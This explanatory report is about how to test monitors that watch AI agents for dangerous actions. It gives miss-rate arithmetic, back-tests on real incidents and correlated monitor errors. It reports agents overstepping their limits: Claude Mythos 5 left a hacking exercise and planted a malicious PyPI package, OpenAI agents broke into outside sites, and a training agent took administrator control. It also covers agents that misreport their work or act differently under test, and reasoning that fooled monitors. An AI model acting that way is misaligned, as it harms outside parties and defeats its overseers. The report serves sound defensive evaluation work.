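Monitors tend to do worse as runs get longer. *StepShield* (2026) measures how often detectors intervene early when an agent goes wrong. An AI judge's early-intervention rate was 71% for runs of 3 to 8 steps, 59% for 9 to 14 steps and 47% for 15 to 20 steps. The rate for a simpler detector, StaticGuard, fell from 34% to 18%. Even the longest of these runs was short for a coding agent, so the rates may fall further in longer runs.

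The judge's rate was 59% when it saw the five preceding steps, 55% when it saw the whole history and 52% when it saw only the current step. *StepShield* attributes the lower rate with the whole history to irrelevant early steps that dilute the signal. For the agent that deletes backups, however, the early instruction to free some disk space is crucial because it shows that nobody asked for the deletion. A monitor that sees only the last five steps would miss that instruction. The company could include the original instructions along with the recent steps, but it would have to test that arrangement separately.

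An average across several monitors can hide a much sharper decline in some of them. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tests monitors on agent sessions of between 2 and 64 turns. Two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results gave no sign of this. In another part of the experiment, the monitors scored about 50% at every length because, by design, no single transcript contained anything to distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one. Longer tests cannot make up for that missing information, but they are the only way to find out which monitors work on long transcripts.

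Suppose the invented company's monitor misses 0.5% of dangerous agents in short runs and 5% in long ones, and that 30% of dangerous runs are long. Its overall miss rate is 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.85%, almost twice the limit for the whole mechanism. In a test of only short transcripts, the measured miss rate would be 0.5% and the monitor would appear to pass. The company should place the same kinds of dangerous action in runs of different lengths, sometimes near the beginning and sometimes after hours of ordinary work, and report the miss rate for each length.

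### What a stand-in must share with the real danger

A test on stand-ins supports a claim about real agents only if the monitor catches the stand-in for the same reason it would catch real dangerous behaviour. In the study of nudges, some models that were explicitly told to act on the nudge declined but still discussed the instruction in their reasoning. The monitor counted these cases as influenced, so it was partly detecting the instruction rather than its effect. In one setting, the monitor's advantage under explicit instructions disappeared once the researchers accounted for these false alarms.

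The company can look for such shortcuts by changing one thing at a time. If it replaces the deletion of the backups with a harmless command and leaves the rest of the transcript alone, the monitor should stop flagging the transcript. If it doesn't, something else is causing the flag, perhaps an ominous remark in the agent's reasoning or an odd file name. The company should also remove the remark and keep the deletion. If the monitor then misses the deletion, it was relying on a clue that a real agent may not provide.

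The stand-ins also have to cover the features that affect the monitor. The FAA fixes the weight of its birds, and critics want it to consider their shape, density and number as well. For a monitor, these features might include the length of the run, whether the agent's reasoning is visible, whether the damage takes one step or several, and how clearly the instructions rule it out. Some features that matter are hard to guess. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. Every judging model rated transcripts generated by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the identity of the generating model accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores. A company that generates all its test transcripts with one model could easily overlook such an effect.

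No stand-in matches the real danger in every respect, so the company has to know whether the remaining differences make the test easier or harder than reality. A monitor that fails an easier test will also fail in use, and passing a harder test is reassuring, but passing an easier test or failing a harder one proves little. If a test is easier in some respects and harder in others, the result can be impossible to interpret. For example, short transcripts with unusually subtle sabotage are easier than reality because they are short and harder because the sabotage is subtle, and nobody can say which effect is larger without testing them separately.

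### Harsh tests and excused failures

Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on how they produced the test transcripts. If the limit on the miss rate is 1%, whether a monitor passes could depend on which stand-in evaluators choose.

A company might try to avoid this choice by testing the monitor on the most cunning agents its testers can devise. If the monitor catches those, it should also catch real dangerous agents that are no harder to catch. The company would then not need to know what real dangerous agents look like, but it would need to know that they are no harder to catch than its test cases.

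But this assumes that cases which are harder in one respect are harder overall, which is unclear even in bird-strike tests. The FAA fires birds at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an aircraft at take-off and landing. Critics want 250 knots, because aircraft may fly that fast at low altitude. According to Downer, the FAA replies that higher speeds would make the test less severe, because 200 knots is more likely to produce the greatest stress at the critical point on the blade. The pilots' association calls this an unproven assumption. Since engineers disagree about whether a faster bird is a harsher test, a company should be cautious about its own ranking of dangerous agents.

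The hardest category to detect also varies between monitors. *AutoMonitor-Bench* describes specification gaming as the hardest category to detect and safety violations as the most explicit. DeepSeek-V3 fits this order, missing 10% of the gaming and 1% of the violations, but GPT-4o-mini missed 18% of the gaming and 49% of the violations. Developers who tested GPT-4o-mini only on specification gaming would have badly underestimated how often it misses safety violations.

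Difficult cases can also be a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI keeps a set of prompts that have previously caused its models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues used these prompts to predict whether types of forbidden content would become more or less common after a new model was released. Among cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the right direction in 7 of 13, about as often as guessing would. A sample of ordinary conversations was right in 12 of 13. The experiment measured how often models misbehave, not how often monitors miss misbehaviour.

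If a monitor misses 10% of the cases in a harsh test, its developers can say that no real agent would behave so cunningly, and they may be right. But if they would have cited a good result as proof of safety, the test can only count in the monitor's favour. Downer describes a similar excuse in bird tests. An engine that seems to have failed may still pass if two birds hit the same fan blade, because the FAA considers this unrepresentative. Under the FAA's rules, an engine that seems to have passed may also fail if the birds missed the right spot.

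The company can make it harder to dismiss missed cases as unrealistic by writing down what makes a test case realistic before anyone runs the monitor on it. People who do not know the results should apply these criteria to every case, including those the monitor caught. The report should state how many cases they excluded and what the miss rate would be with those cases included.

The company can estimate how often harsh cases would occur instead of dismissing a bad result on them. If the monitor misses 10% of harsh cases and 0.5% of the others, and harsh cases make up 5% of real demands, its overall miss rate is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.00975, just below 0.01. If they make up 10%, the rate is 0.0145. Estimating the share of harsh cases puts a number on the developers' claim that real agents are rarely so cunning, and other people can then ask what supports that number.

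### Agents that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the agent recognises it, and current models are good at recognising tests. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. When shown one transcript of each kind, the models correctly picked out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family was the best at it.

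These figures show what models can do when asked. A model busy with a task may not consider the question, though some do. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it thought it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They found such signs in 27% of runs in a set of scheming tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. When they asked the model directly, it classified at least 98.9% of the runs in every set of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

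OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, offers some evidence about the direction of this influence. All three openly available models in the study behaved unsafely less often in runs where they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, was unsafe in 24% of those runs and 39% of the others. This does not prove that suspicion made the models more careful, since some tasks may be both safer and more obviously artificial.

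Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In one run in *SayDo*, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse to pour a liquid. It then guessed that the testers wanted it to pour, and did so. Li and colleagues note that models may behave badly in a simulation because they realise their actions have no consequences.

Either effect can spoil the test of the company's monitor. If agents behave well when they suspect a test, the company gets fewer dangerous transcripts, and the ones it gets come disproportionately from agents that didn't suspect anything. If agents misbehave because nothing is at stake, they have no reason to hide what they do, and the monitor will catch them too easily. The monitor is usually an AI model too, and may detect that a transcript is artificial. It could then flag actions more readily than usual, or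 dismiss the deletion as part of an exercise. The company can check for this by having a separate model rate how artificial each transcript looks, then comparing the monitor's miss rates on the most and least convincing transcripts.

### Tests built from real traffic

Many tests are recognisable by their artificial surroundings, so several groups have tried to make them more like ordinary use. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, use a model to simulate the user and the surroundings. At each step, the simulator drafts several possible actions, a copy of the model under test suggests how to make them more realistic, and the simulator continues with the most convincing one. For coding tests, they also run the model inside the kind of software used to run deployed agents. They found that using extra computing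 power to improve realism compared well with using the same amount for more attempts to provoke misbehaviour.

Researchers can also base tests on real work. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute summarised tasks their colleagues had given a coding agent and reran them in a test environment. This lets them tell whether the task or the test environment makes the agent suspect it is being tested. A strange task matters less if the agent also receives such tasks in real use, because it would be just as suspicious there.

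Williams and colleagues take real conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and have a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones. The method also predicted how often models would misbehave after release, mostly to within a factor of two to five. However, it underestimated the calculator habit in GPT-5.4, predicting it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies when the true figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real service.

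Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change files and other systems. To keep an untested agent away from the real systems, Williams and colleagues had another model invent the results of its tool calls. At first, a model that compared a simulated run with the real one mistook the simulation for the real run only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of past tool results and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

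A test that reuses real conversations still contains some traces of how the company made it. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real conversations with messages from another model. The model that generated the original conversation still affected how artificial the result looked, by about as much as before. They recommend taking the real transcripts from the same model family as the model under test.

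Outside assessors usually have no access to a company's private records, so Williams and colleagues repeated their experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. That is still accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common. But OpenAI points out that people who volunteered their conversations may have left out sensitive ones, and that people use AI differently now. WildChat also contains only chats, so the result may not carry over to agents.

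The invented company could apply the same idea to its backups by taking real requests to free disk space, rebuilding each server as it was at the time, and letting the agent work on the copy. The instructions, files and run length would then be close to those in real use, and any deletions would do no harm. But in most runs the agent would do nothing dangerous. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. At the company's rate, 1 million simulated runs would produce about one dangerous transcript. To get the 299 it needs, the company would still have to provoke the agent or train it to misbehave, and then explain why the monitor should work as well on an agent that misbehaves on its own.

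## Checking the monitor against real incidents and live traffic

In a back-test, the company runs the monitor on the transcript of a real incident and checks whether, and how early, the monitor raises a flag. The company can learn a lot from this because it doesn't have to argue that the incident resembles the real danger, as it would with any stand-in.

However, real incidents are scarce. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If a monitor flagged all 44, that would show with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 7%, which is still far from the invented company's 1%. AI companies also don't publish every incident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity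 incident with early version of Claude* mentions that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites, which OpenAI did not disclose until Reuters reported it.

### Back-tests on Claude's break-ins

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to outside systems during hacking exercises. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 had the task of hacking a fictional company. It reached the real internet at its 30th action. By its 69th, it had decided to plant a malicious package on PyPI, a public website where programmers get most of their Python software. It succeeded at about its 1,400th action, and 15 outside machines installed the package.

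The model's reasoning generally described the internet as a simulation and explained away evidence that it was real. The researchers showed each tool result by itself to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. The model had clearly described the systems as real in only about 1% of its actions during the incident.

This reasoning also misled a monitor. Anthropic back-tested part of its offline monitoring, which consists of a Claude model instructed to look for sabotage, followed by a second filter. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the activity as allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%.

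Another incident suggests that monitors should not ignore an agent's reasoning. An internal research model gained access to another organisation's system, eventually realised that the system was real, and stopped its attack. The monitor would have flagged this incident, but probably only because the model described the harm in its reasoning. When given only the actions, the monitor did not flag it. The researchers suggest that it may be hard to tell from the rest of the transcript that the model had harmed anyone.

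They also tested two kinds of safeguard from Anthropic's products. The auto-mode classifier checks an agent's actions before they take effect and can block them. The cyber classifiers look for hacking.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline monitor, reasoning shown | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | Flags the incident |
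| Offline monitor, reasoning removed | Flags about 50% of actions | No figure | No flag |
| Auto-mode classifier | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% of actions | Blocks 7% of actions |
| Cyber classifiers, actions only | Flag over 40% of turns | Flag over 40% of turns | Flag over 40% of turns |

A single flag may be enough to stop an agent, so the share of actions flagged doesn't give the monitor's miss rate. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, so flagging 1% of them would give about 19 flags, yet Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the incident, perhaps because a few scattered flags would have looked like false alarms. The timing of flags also matters. A flag at the 100th action could have kept the package off PyPI, but by the 1,500th it could only have limited the damage. The invented company should therefore report how long before the first serious harm its monitor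 raised a flag that would have led to a stop.

The cyber classifiers appear to have done best, since they would have blocked all three runs. When the researchers included the instructions, the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, long before anything had gone wrong. They were probably reacting to the description of a hacking exercise, so they would probably trigger on a harmless exercise too. Anthropic does not use them in hacking tests because they flag too much. This kind of oversensitivity can easily look like good performance in a back-test, so the company should also run its monitor on harmless transcripts from the same type of work.

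A recording also can't show how an agent would have reacted to being stopped. In a few trials, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points where the auto-mode classifier would have blocked it. The model often tried a similar action another way and was blocked again. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, generally gave up that attack after a block.

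### Monitors improved with hindsight

OpenAI reports a more favourable result, claiming that its newer monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That would have left time to act, but the agents had regained internet access about three days before the break-in, so they may already have been online by the time of the alert.

A larger problem is that OpenAI knew about the incident when it made this claim. The company says hindsight helped it recognise this type of behaviour when it reviewed past runs, and the people who improved its monitor presumably had the same advantage. A test is good evidence only if a bad monitor would probably fail it, but even a bad monitor will pass if developers can adjust it until it flags a known incident.

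Suppose each draft of a monitor has a 50% chance of catching an incident its developers have never seen. They try five drafts on a known incident and keep one that catches it. If the drafts succeed or fail independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one will catch it. But the draft they keep still has only a 50% chance of catching the next incident unlike the first.

A failed back-test is more informative than a passed one, because nobody adjusts a monitor to make it miss an incident. Anthropic found that its offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5. It also reported that some new monitors, which block attempts to escape a test environment, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. The first finding is stronger evidence than the second.

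The invented company can make its back-tests fairer by using incidents in the order they were discovered. It fixes a version of the monitor, waits for new incidents to be found, and runs the unchanged version on them. Afterwards the developers may use those incidents to improve the monitor, but no longer to test it. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August, so that incident could have served as a fresh test of any monitor finished in July. It would not have differed much from the earlier three, though, since all four occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner.

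If the monitor's training is automatic, the company could also train it on all but one incident, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each incident. This doesn't work if people write the monitor's instructions by hand, because they can't forget the incident they are supposed to leave out.

A back-test also assumes that the transcript would have reached the monitor. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning, including in internal coding agents and long-running sessions. But this monitoring focused on coding agents used inside the company rather than research runs, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of a research test. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to training runs and tests of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. A successful back-test on a transcript from a contractor's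 laptop would give the invented company little assurance if nobody had connected that laptop to the monitor.

Anthropic's first search for incidents missed one for a similar reason. The company used an AI agent to find transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR to investigate. The missed incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A better judge of suspicious behaviour would not have caught it, because the search did not include its transcript.

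### Reading transcripts that nobody flagged

Back-tests are also likely to make a monitor look better than it is, because they can only use incidents that somebody found. They leave out any that the monitor missed and nobody else noticed. The obvious way to look for these is to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts from the archive.

The invented company might read 3,000 of them, which would take about 500 hours at ten minutes each. If none is dangerous, the zero-failure bound puts the share of dangerous transcripts below 3/3,000, or 0.1%, at 95% confidence. In 10 million transcripts, that still allows for up to about 10,000 misses. The company expects only ten dangerous transcripts a year, so it would learn almost nothing from the sample about whether the monitor missed any of them.

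A much larger sample does not help enough. If the archive contains exactly one missed case, the chance of finding it equals the share of the archive that the company reads. For a 95% chance, the company has to read 95% of its traffic, which would occupy more than 900 full-time reviewers for a year. With ten missed cases, reading about 26% would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. These figures assume that a reader recognises every dangerous transcript. If the archive has one missed case, a reader who recognises nine out of ten would have only a 90% chance of finding the one missed case even after reading everything.

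Random samples are much better at finding common problems. If the logging software cuts off 1 in 500 transcripts before the dangerous part could appear, a sample of 3,000 will contain about six of them. The sample may also reveal minor misbehaviour that is frequent enough to count, such as agents claiming to have run a test when they haven't. A company can get these findings with only a few hundred hours of reading and use them to improve the monitor.

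To search a whole archive, a company has to use software for most of the reading. Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. In the second, a Claude model reviewed those transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

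The result is reassuring about one kind of incident, but it depends on how often each stage misses a case. The search found all four incidents that were already known when Anthropic began it, but even if these were a fair test, the miss rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. An agent that destroyed backups on an internal server might never need a public web address, so the first stage could discard its transcript before it reached the Claude model.

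OpenAI's investigation shows why searching old records is worthwhile despite these limits. The company found that an agent had first left a message for others on 12 May, more than six weeks before the alert of 27 June. It also reviewed millions of past runs and found agents that had overstepped their bounds during training. One had to make a post on a local test website show a particular update time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. Training rewarded it for success. This would hardly count as dangerous, but it suggests what kinds of behaviour to include in the next tests.

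### Reading the most suspicious transcripts first

Many monitors give every transcript a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. Suppose the invented company's monitor flags the 10,000 highest-scoring transcripts of the year, and eight of them are dangerous. Reviewers then read the next 10,000 and find two more. The monitor has therefore missed at least two of ten dangerous transcripts, which is twenty times the permitted rate. Finding this out took about one reviewer's working year.

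However, the two discoveries provide little information about the remaining 9.98 million transcripts. If the company reads a random 3,000 of those and finds no misses, the upper bound on further misses is about 9,980. The same result would have given a bound of 9,990 before anyone read the high-scoring transcripts.

The monitor's lower scores for the remaining transcripts don't show that those transcripts are safer, because the company is trying to find that same monitor's mistakes. An agent like Mythos 5, whose reasoning persuades the monitor that nothing is wrong, may get a very low score. The company could rank the transcripts again with a monitor that sees only actions and results, and read the ones on which the two monitors disagree most. This might catch an agent whose reasoning misleads the first monitor, but it would miss one that looks harmless to both.

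The company can also read a sample of unflagged transcripts from across the full range of scores. For example, it might read the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts, 1 in 100 of the next 100,000, and 1 in 5,000 of the rest, which comes to about 13,000 transcripts. To estimate the total number of misses, it counts each dangerous transcript from the top group once, each one from the middle group 100 times, and each one from the bottom group 5,000 times.

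With two misses in the top group and none elsewhere, the estimate is two. One miss in the bottom group would raise it to 5,002. The method is correct on average, but when dangerous transcripts are this rare, its estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high. The company should investigate any miss found in the bottom group closely instead of relying on the estimate, because it may be an isolated case or the first sign that the monitor misses a whole class of dangerous transcripts.

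### Estimating misses from two searches

Biologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. In the capture-recapture method, they catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. If half of the second batch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half of all the fish.

A company can apply it to two independent searches for dangerous transcripts. If the first search finds A cases, the second finds B, and M cases appear in both, the estimated total is

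A × B / M

For example, the monitor finds eight dangerous transcripts. A separate team that hasn't seen the monitor's results finds five, four of which the monitor also found. The estimated total is 8 × 5 / 4 = 10. The two searches found nine different cases, so about one is probably still missing. The monitor missed one of the team's five cases, which suggests a miss rate of about 20%.

With so few cases, the estimate is very uncertain. A monitor that catches four out of five cases could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%, at 95% confidence. The total could therefore be anywhere from nine, the number already found, to about 28. This range is still far more useful than the bound of 10,000 from a random sample, and it requires only two searches that each find a reasonable share of the cases.

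The more serious problem is that the searches may overlook the same cases. Suppose there are 20 dangerous transcripts. Ten contain an obvious deletion, and in the other ten a series of innocent-looking steps causes the damage. If neither search can recognise the second kind, one might find eight of the obvious cases and the other might find five, with four in common. The estimate would again be ten, and no one could tell from these counts that another ten cases existed.

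Anthropic's two searches show how the formula can mislead. The first found three incidents, and the second found the same three plus a fourth. The formula therefore gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which implies that none are missing. This estimate is unreliable because the company began the second search after it had already found the fourth incident, which prompted the search, and it knew what all four looked like. Both searches also used AI to look for unexpected internet access, so both could have missed a different kind of incident.

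Two AI monitors that read the same transcripts will probably share many blind spots, especially if the same company trained them, so it is better to start the second search from different evidence. The invented company could list backups that disappeared, permissions that changed without a request, and complaints from customers, then trace each one to the agent responsible. An agent's reasoning, however persuasive, would not affect this list. The search would miss agents that tried to do harm and failed, so the company should apply the formula only to cases that caused damage.

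### Searching without a definition of misbehaviour

All these searches need a person or program to recognise a dangerous transcript, and this can fail. In *Hodoscope*, published in April 2026, researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up the answer in a project's stored history, and the model called this a routine step in an investigation. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing that kind of cheating.

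Hodoscope avoids asking whether an action is bad. It looks for actions that are much more common in one group of transcripts than in others, and leaves the judgement to a person. The groups might be different models doing the same tasks, or one model doing different tasks. The method works as follows:

1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, covering what the agent did and why, and leaves out file names and other details of the project.
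2. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software uses these to place every action on a two-dimensional map.
3. For each point on the map, the software estimates how densely one group's actions cluster there and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
4. A person reads actions from the areas with the largest difference. To avoid showing the same behaviour repeatedly, the software prefers actions that are far from those the person has already seen.

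The researchers tried this on three sets of coding tests in which some agents had cheated. In each set, they counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case. The averages were 1, 4 and 3, compared with 6, 91 and 29 for actions drawn at random. The first set contained the loophole they had discovered with Hodoscope. After the organisers closed it, the model that had benefited most dropped from a score of 50% to about 19%.

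The cheating in these sets was far more common than dangerous behaviour at the invented company. In the set where random reading took 91 actions, about 1.1% of all actions were cheating. *Hodoscope* warns that behaviour occurring in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster. The method also loses much of its advantage if every group misbehaves equally often, because the groups then do not differ in this respect.

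It would therefore be a good way to notice a new behavior, but a poor way to find ten unrelated cases in 10 million transcripts. When the company switches its agents to a new model, it can compare the new model's first week of transcripts with the old model's last week. If the new agents have started shortening the retention period of backups to free disk space, those actions may appear as a cluster even though no rule mentions retention periods. Reviewers can then decide whether the behavior is dangerous and, if it is, add it to the monitor's tests.

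Adding the examples to the monitor's instructions does not always improve detection. The researchers gave several monitors six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope. At a 5% false alarm rate, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36% to 44%, but the rate for GPT-5.4-mini, a much better monitor, fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on particular tricks at the expense of its broader judgement. After any such change, the company has to test the monitor again on all the other classes.

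### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A company can try to predict how common rare cases are from cases that nearly happened, instead of looking for the rare cases directly. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that produces a harmless answer in one test may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the request's elicitation probability.

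Small chances add up over many requests. If a million requests each have a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one. Some requests are usually much riskier than others, and a larger set is likely to include riskier ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest chance of a harmful answer to any single request tends to rise regularly with the number of requests, so it can be extrapolated to larger numbers.

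Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 request in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n, −log Q(n) falls by a constant factor each time n increases tenfold. Suppose a company measures 1,000 requests and finds that Q(100) is 10^−8 and Q(1,000) is 10^−4. The exponent has halved, so the forecast halves it again at each step:

| Number of requests, n | Elicitation probability exceeded by 1 request in n | Source |
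| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.00000001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | Forecast |

Even the riskiest of the first thousand requests would almost never produce a harmful answer. The forecast is that 100,000 requests will include one that produces a harmful answer about one time in ten. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest values in the sample instead of relying on two.

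Tests of the method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the measurements.

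Jones and colleagues also gave a model up to 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of how many sets would lead the model to choose a bad answer were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average. The researchers caution that such answers might not reflect how a model behaves in more open-ended situations.

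The invented company could use a forecast like this to check its assumption of ten dangerous transcripts a year. It can't confirm that number by counting flags, because it doesn't know how many cases the monitor misses. Suppose it measures the risk in 10,000 representative tasks and extrapolates to 10 million, a thousandfold increase, which is the largest that Jones and colleagues tested. If the forecast is ten and may be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the true number could be from one to 100. At 100 demands a year, even a mechanism that just met its target would let through about one dangerous episode a year.

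Measuring the risk of each task would also be difficult. To find out whether an agent has a one in a million chance of deleting the backups, the company would have to run the same task millions of times. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing a specific harmful answer and computing the probability that the model assigned to it, which takes a single calculation. But an agent can do the same damage through many different sequences of actions, so the probability of any one sequence would not give the total risk.

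The forecasts also assume that future requests will come from the same mix as the sample. A person who wants to misuse an agent may change tactics after each failure, and a company may start giving its agents new kinds of work. Jones and colleagues did not test such changes, but they suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic. If the highest elicitation probability in each week's tasks rises faster than the fitted line predicts, the company can investigate before an agent does anything dangerous.

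## Combining monitors and human reviewers

A monitor that misses 5% of dangerous transcripts far exceeds the invented company's limit of 1%. The company might add a second monitor that also misses 5%, and stop an agent whenever either one raises a flag. If their misses were independent, only 0.25% of dangerous transcripts (5% of 5%) would get past both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a set of safeguards fails only once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby call such multiplication naive. Some situations are hard for every safeguard, and running enough tests to confirm that failures are independent isn't feasible.

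### Why two monitors miss the same transcripts

If monitor A has a miss rate of pA and monitor B has a miss rate of pB, the probability that both miss a dangerous transcript is

pA × pB + covariance

The covariance measures how strongly the two monitors' misses coincide. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the monitors tend to miss the same transcripts, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

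Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 why the covariance is usually positive. They considered programs that separate teams write to the same specification. In their model, the teams tend to find the same demands easy and the same ones difficult (summarised in Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026, *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*). Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular demand. Two programs chosen separately both fail on it with probability θ². The average of θ² over all demands equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ, so the programs fail independently only if every demand is equally difficult.

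Suppose one dangerous transcript in ten is hard, and each monitor misses 41% of the hard ones and 1% of the rest. Each monitor's overall miss rate is 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05, as before. But the chance that both miss is 0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.017, or 1.7%. That is over the company's limit and nearly seven times what it would be if the misses were independent. Almost all the joint misses are hard transcripts. A third monitor of the same kind would lower the figure to 0.7%, compared with about 0.01% if the misses were independent.

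In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed in different ways, where a demand can be difficult for one program and easy for the other. The covariance then depends on how much the difficult demands overlap, and it can be negative. If a different tenth of the transcripts is hard for each monitor, each still misses 5%, but only 0.09% get past both. The company should therefore look for a monitor with different weaknesses, even if its miss rate is no better.

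### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without communicating with one another. The program decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases. Programs failed on the same cases significantly more often than independence would predict, and later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

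In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Using five agent systems, many models and three programming languages, they obtained 48 programs that passed the initial tests. On 429 of the million cases, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 cases expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same error, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. Even when imperfect programs were written in different languages, 81 of 146 pairs failed on exactly the same cases.

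Combining programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. Voting could not remove the error that many programs shared.

Almeida and colleagues found that pairing a program written by a person with one written by an AI model usually worked better than pairing two of the same kind. In one task, they compared programs that each failed on about 1 case in 100,000. Counting a pair as failing only when both programs failed cut the failure rate by a factor of 119 for two AI programs, 212 for two human-written programs and 407 for a mixed pair. If the failures had been independent, the factor would have been 100,000. On another task, some mixed pairs failed together less often than independent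 programs would, which is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had allowed for.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI models from different companies learn from similar data and often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

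Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that they always err together. The correlation between leading models' errors and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so they might raise far too many false alarms as monitors.

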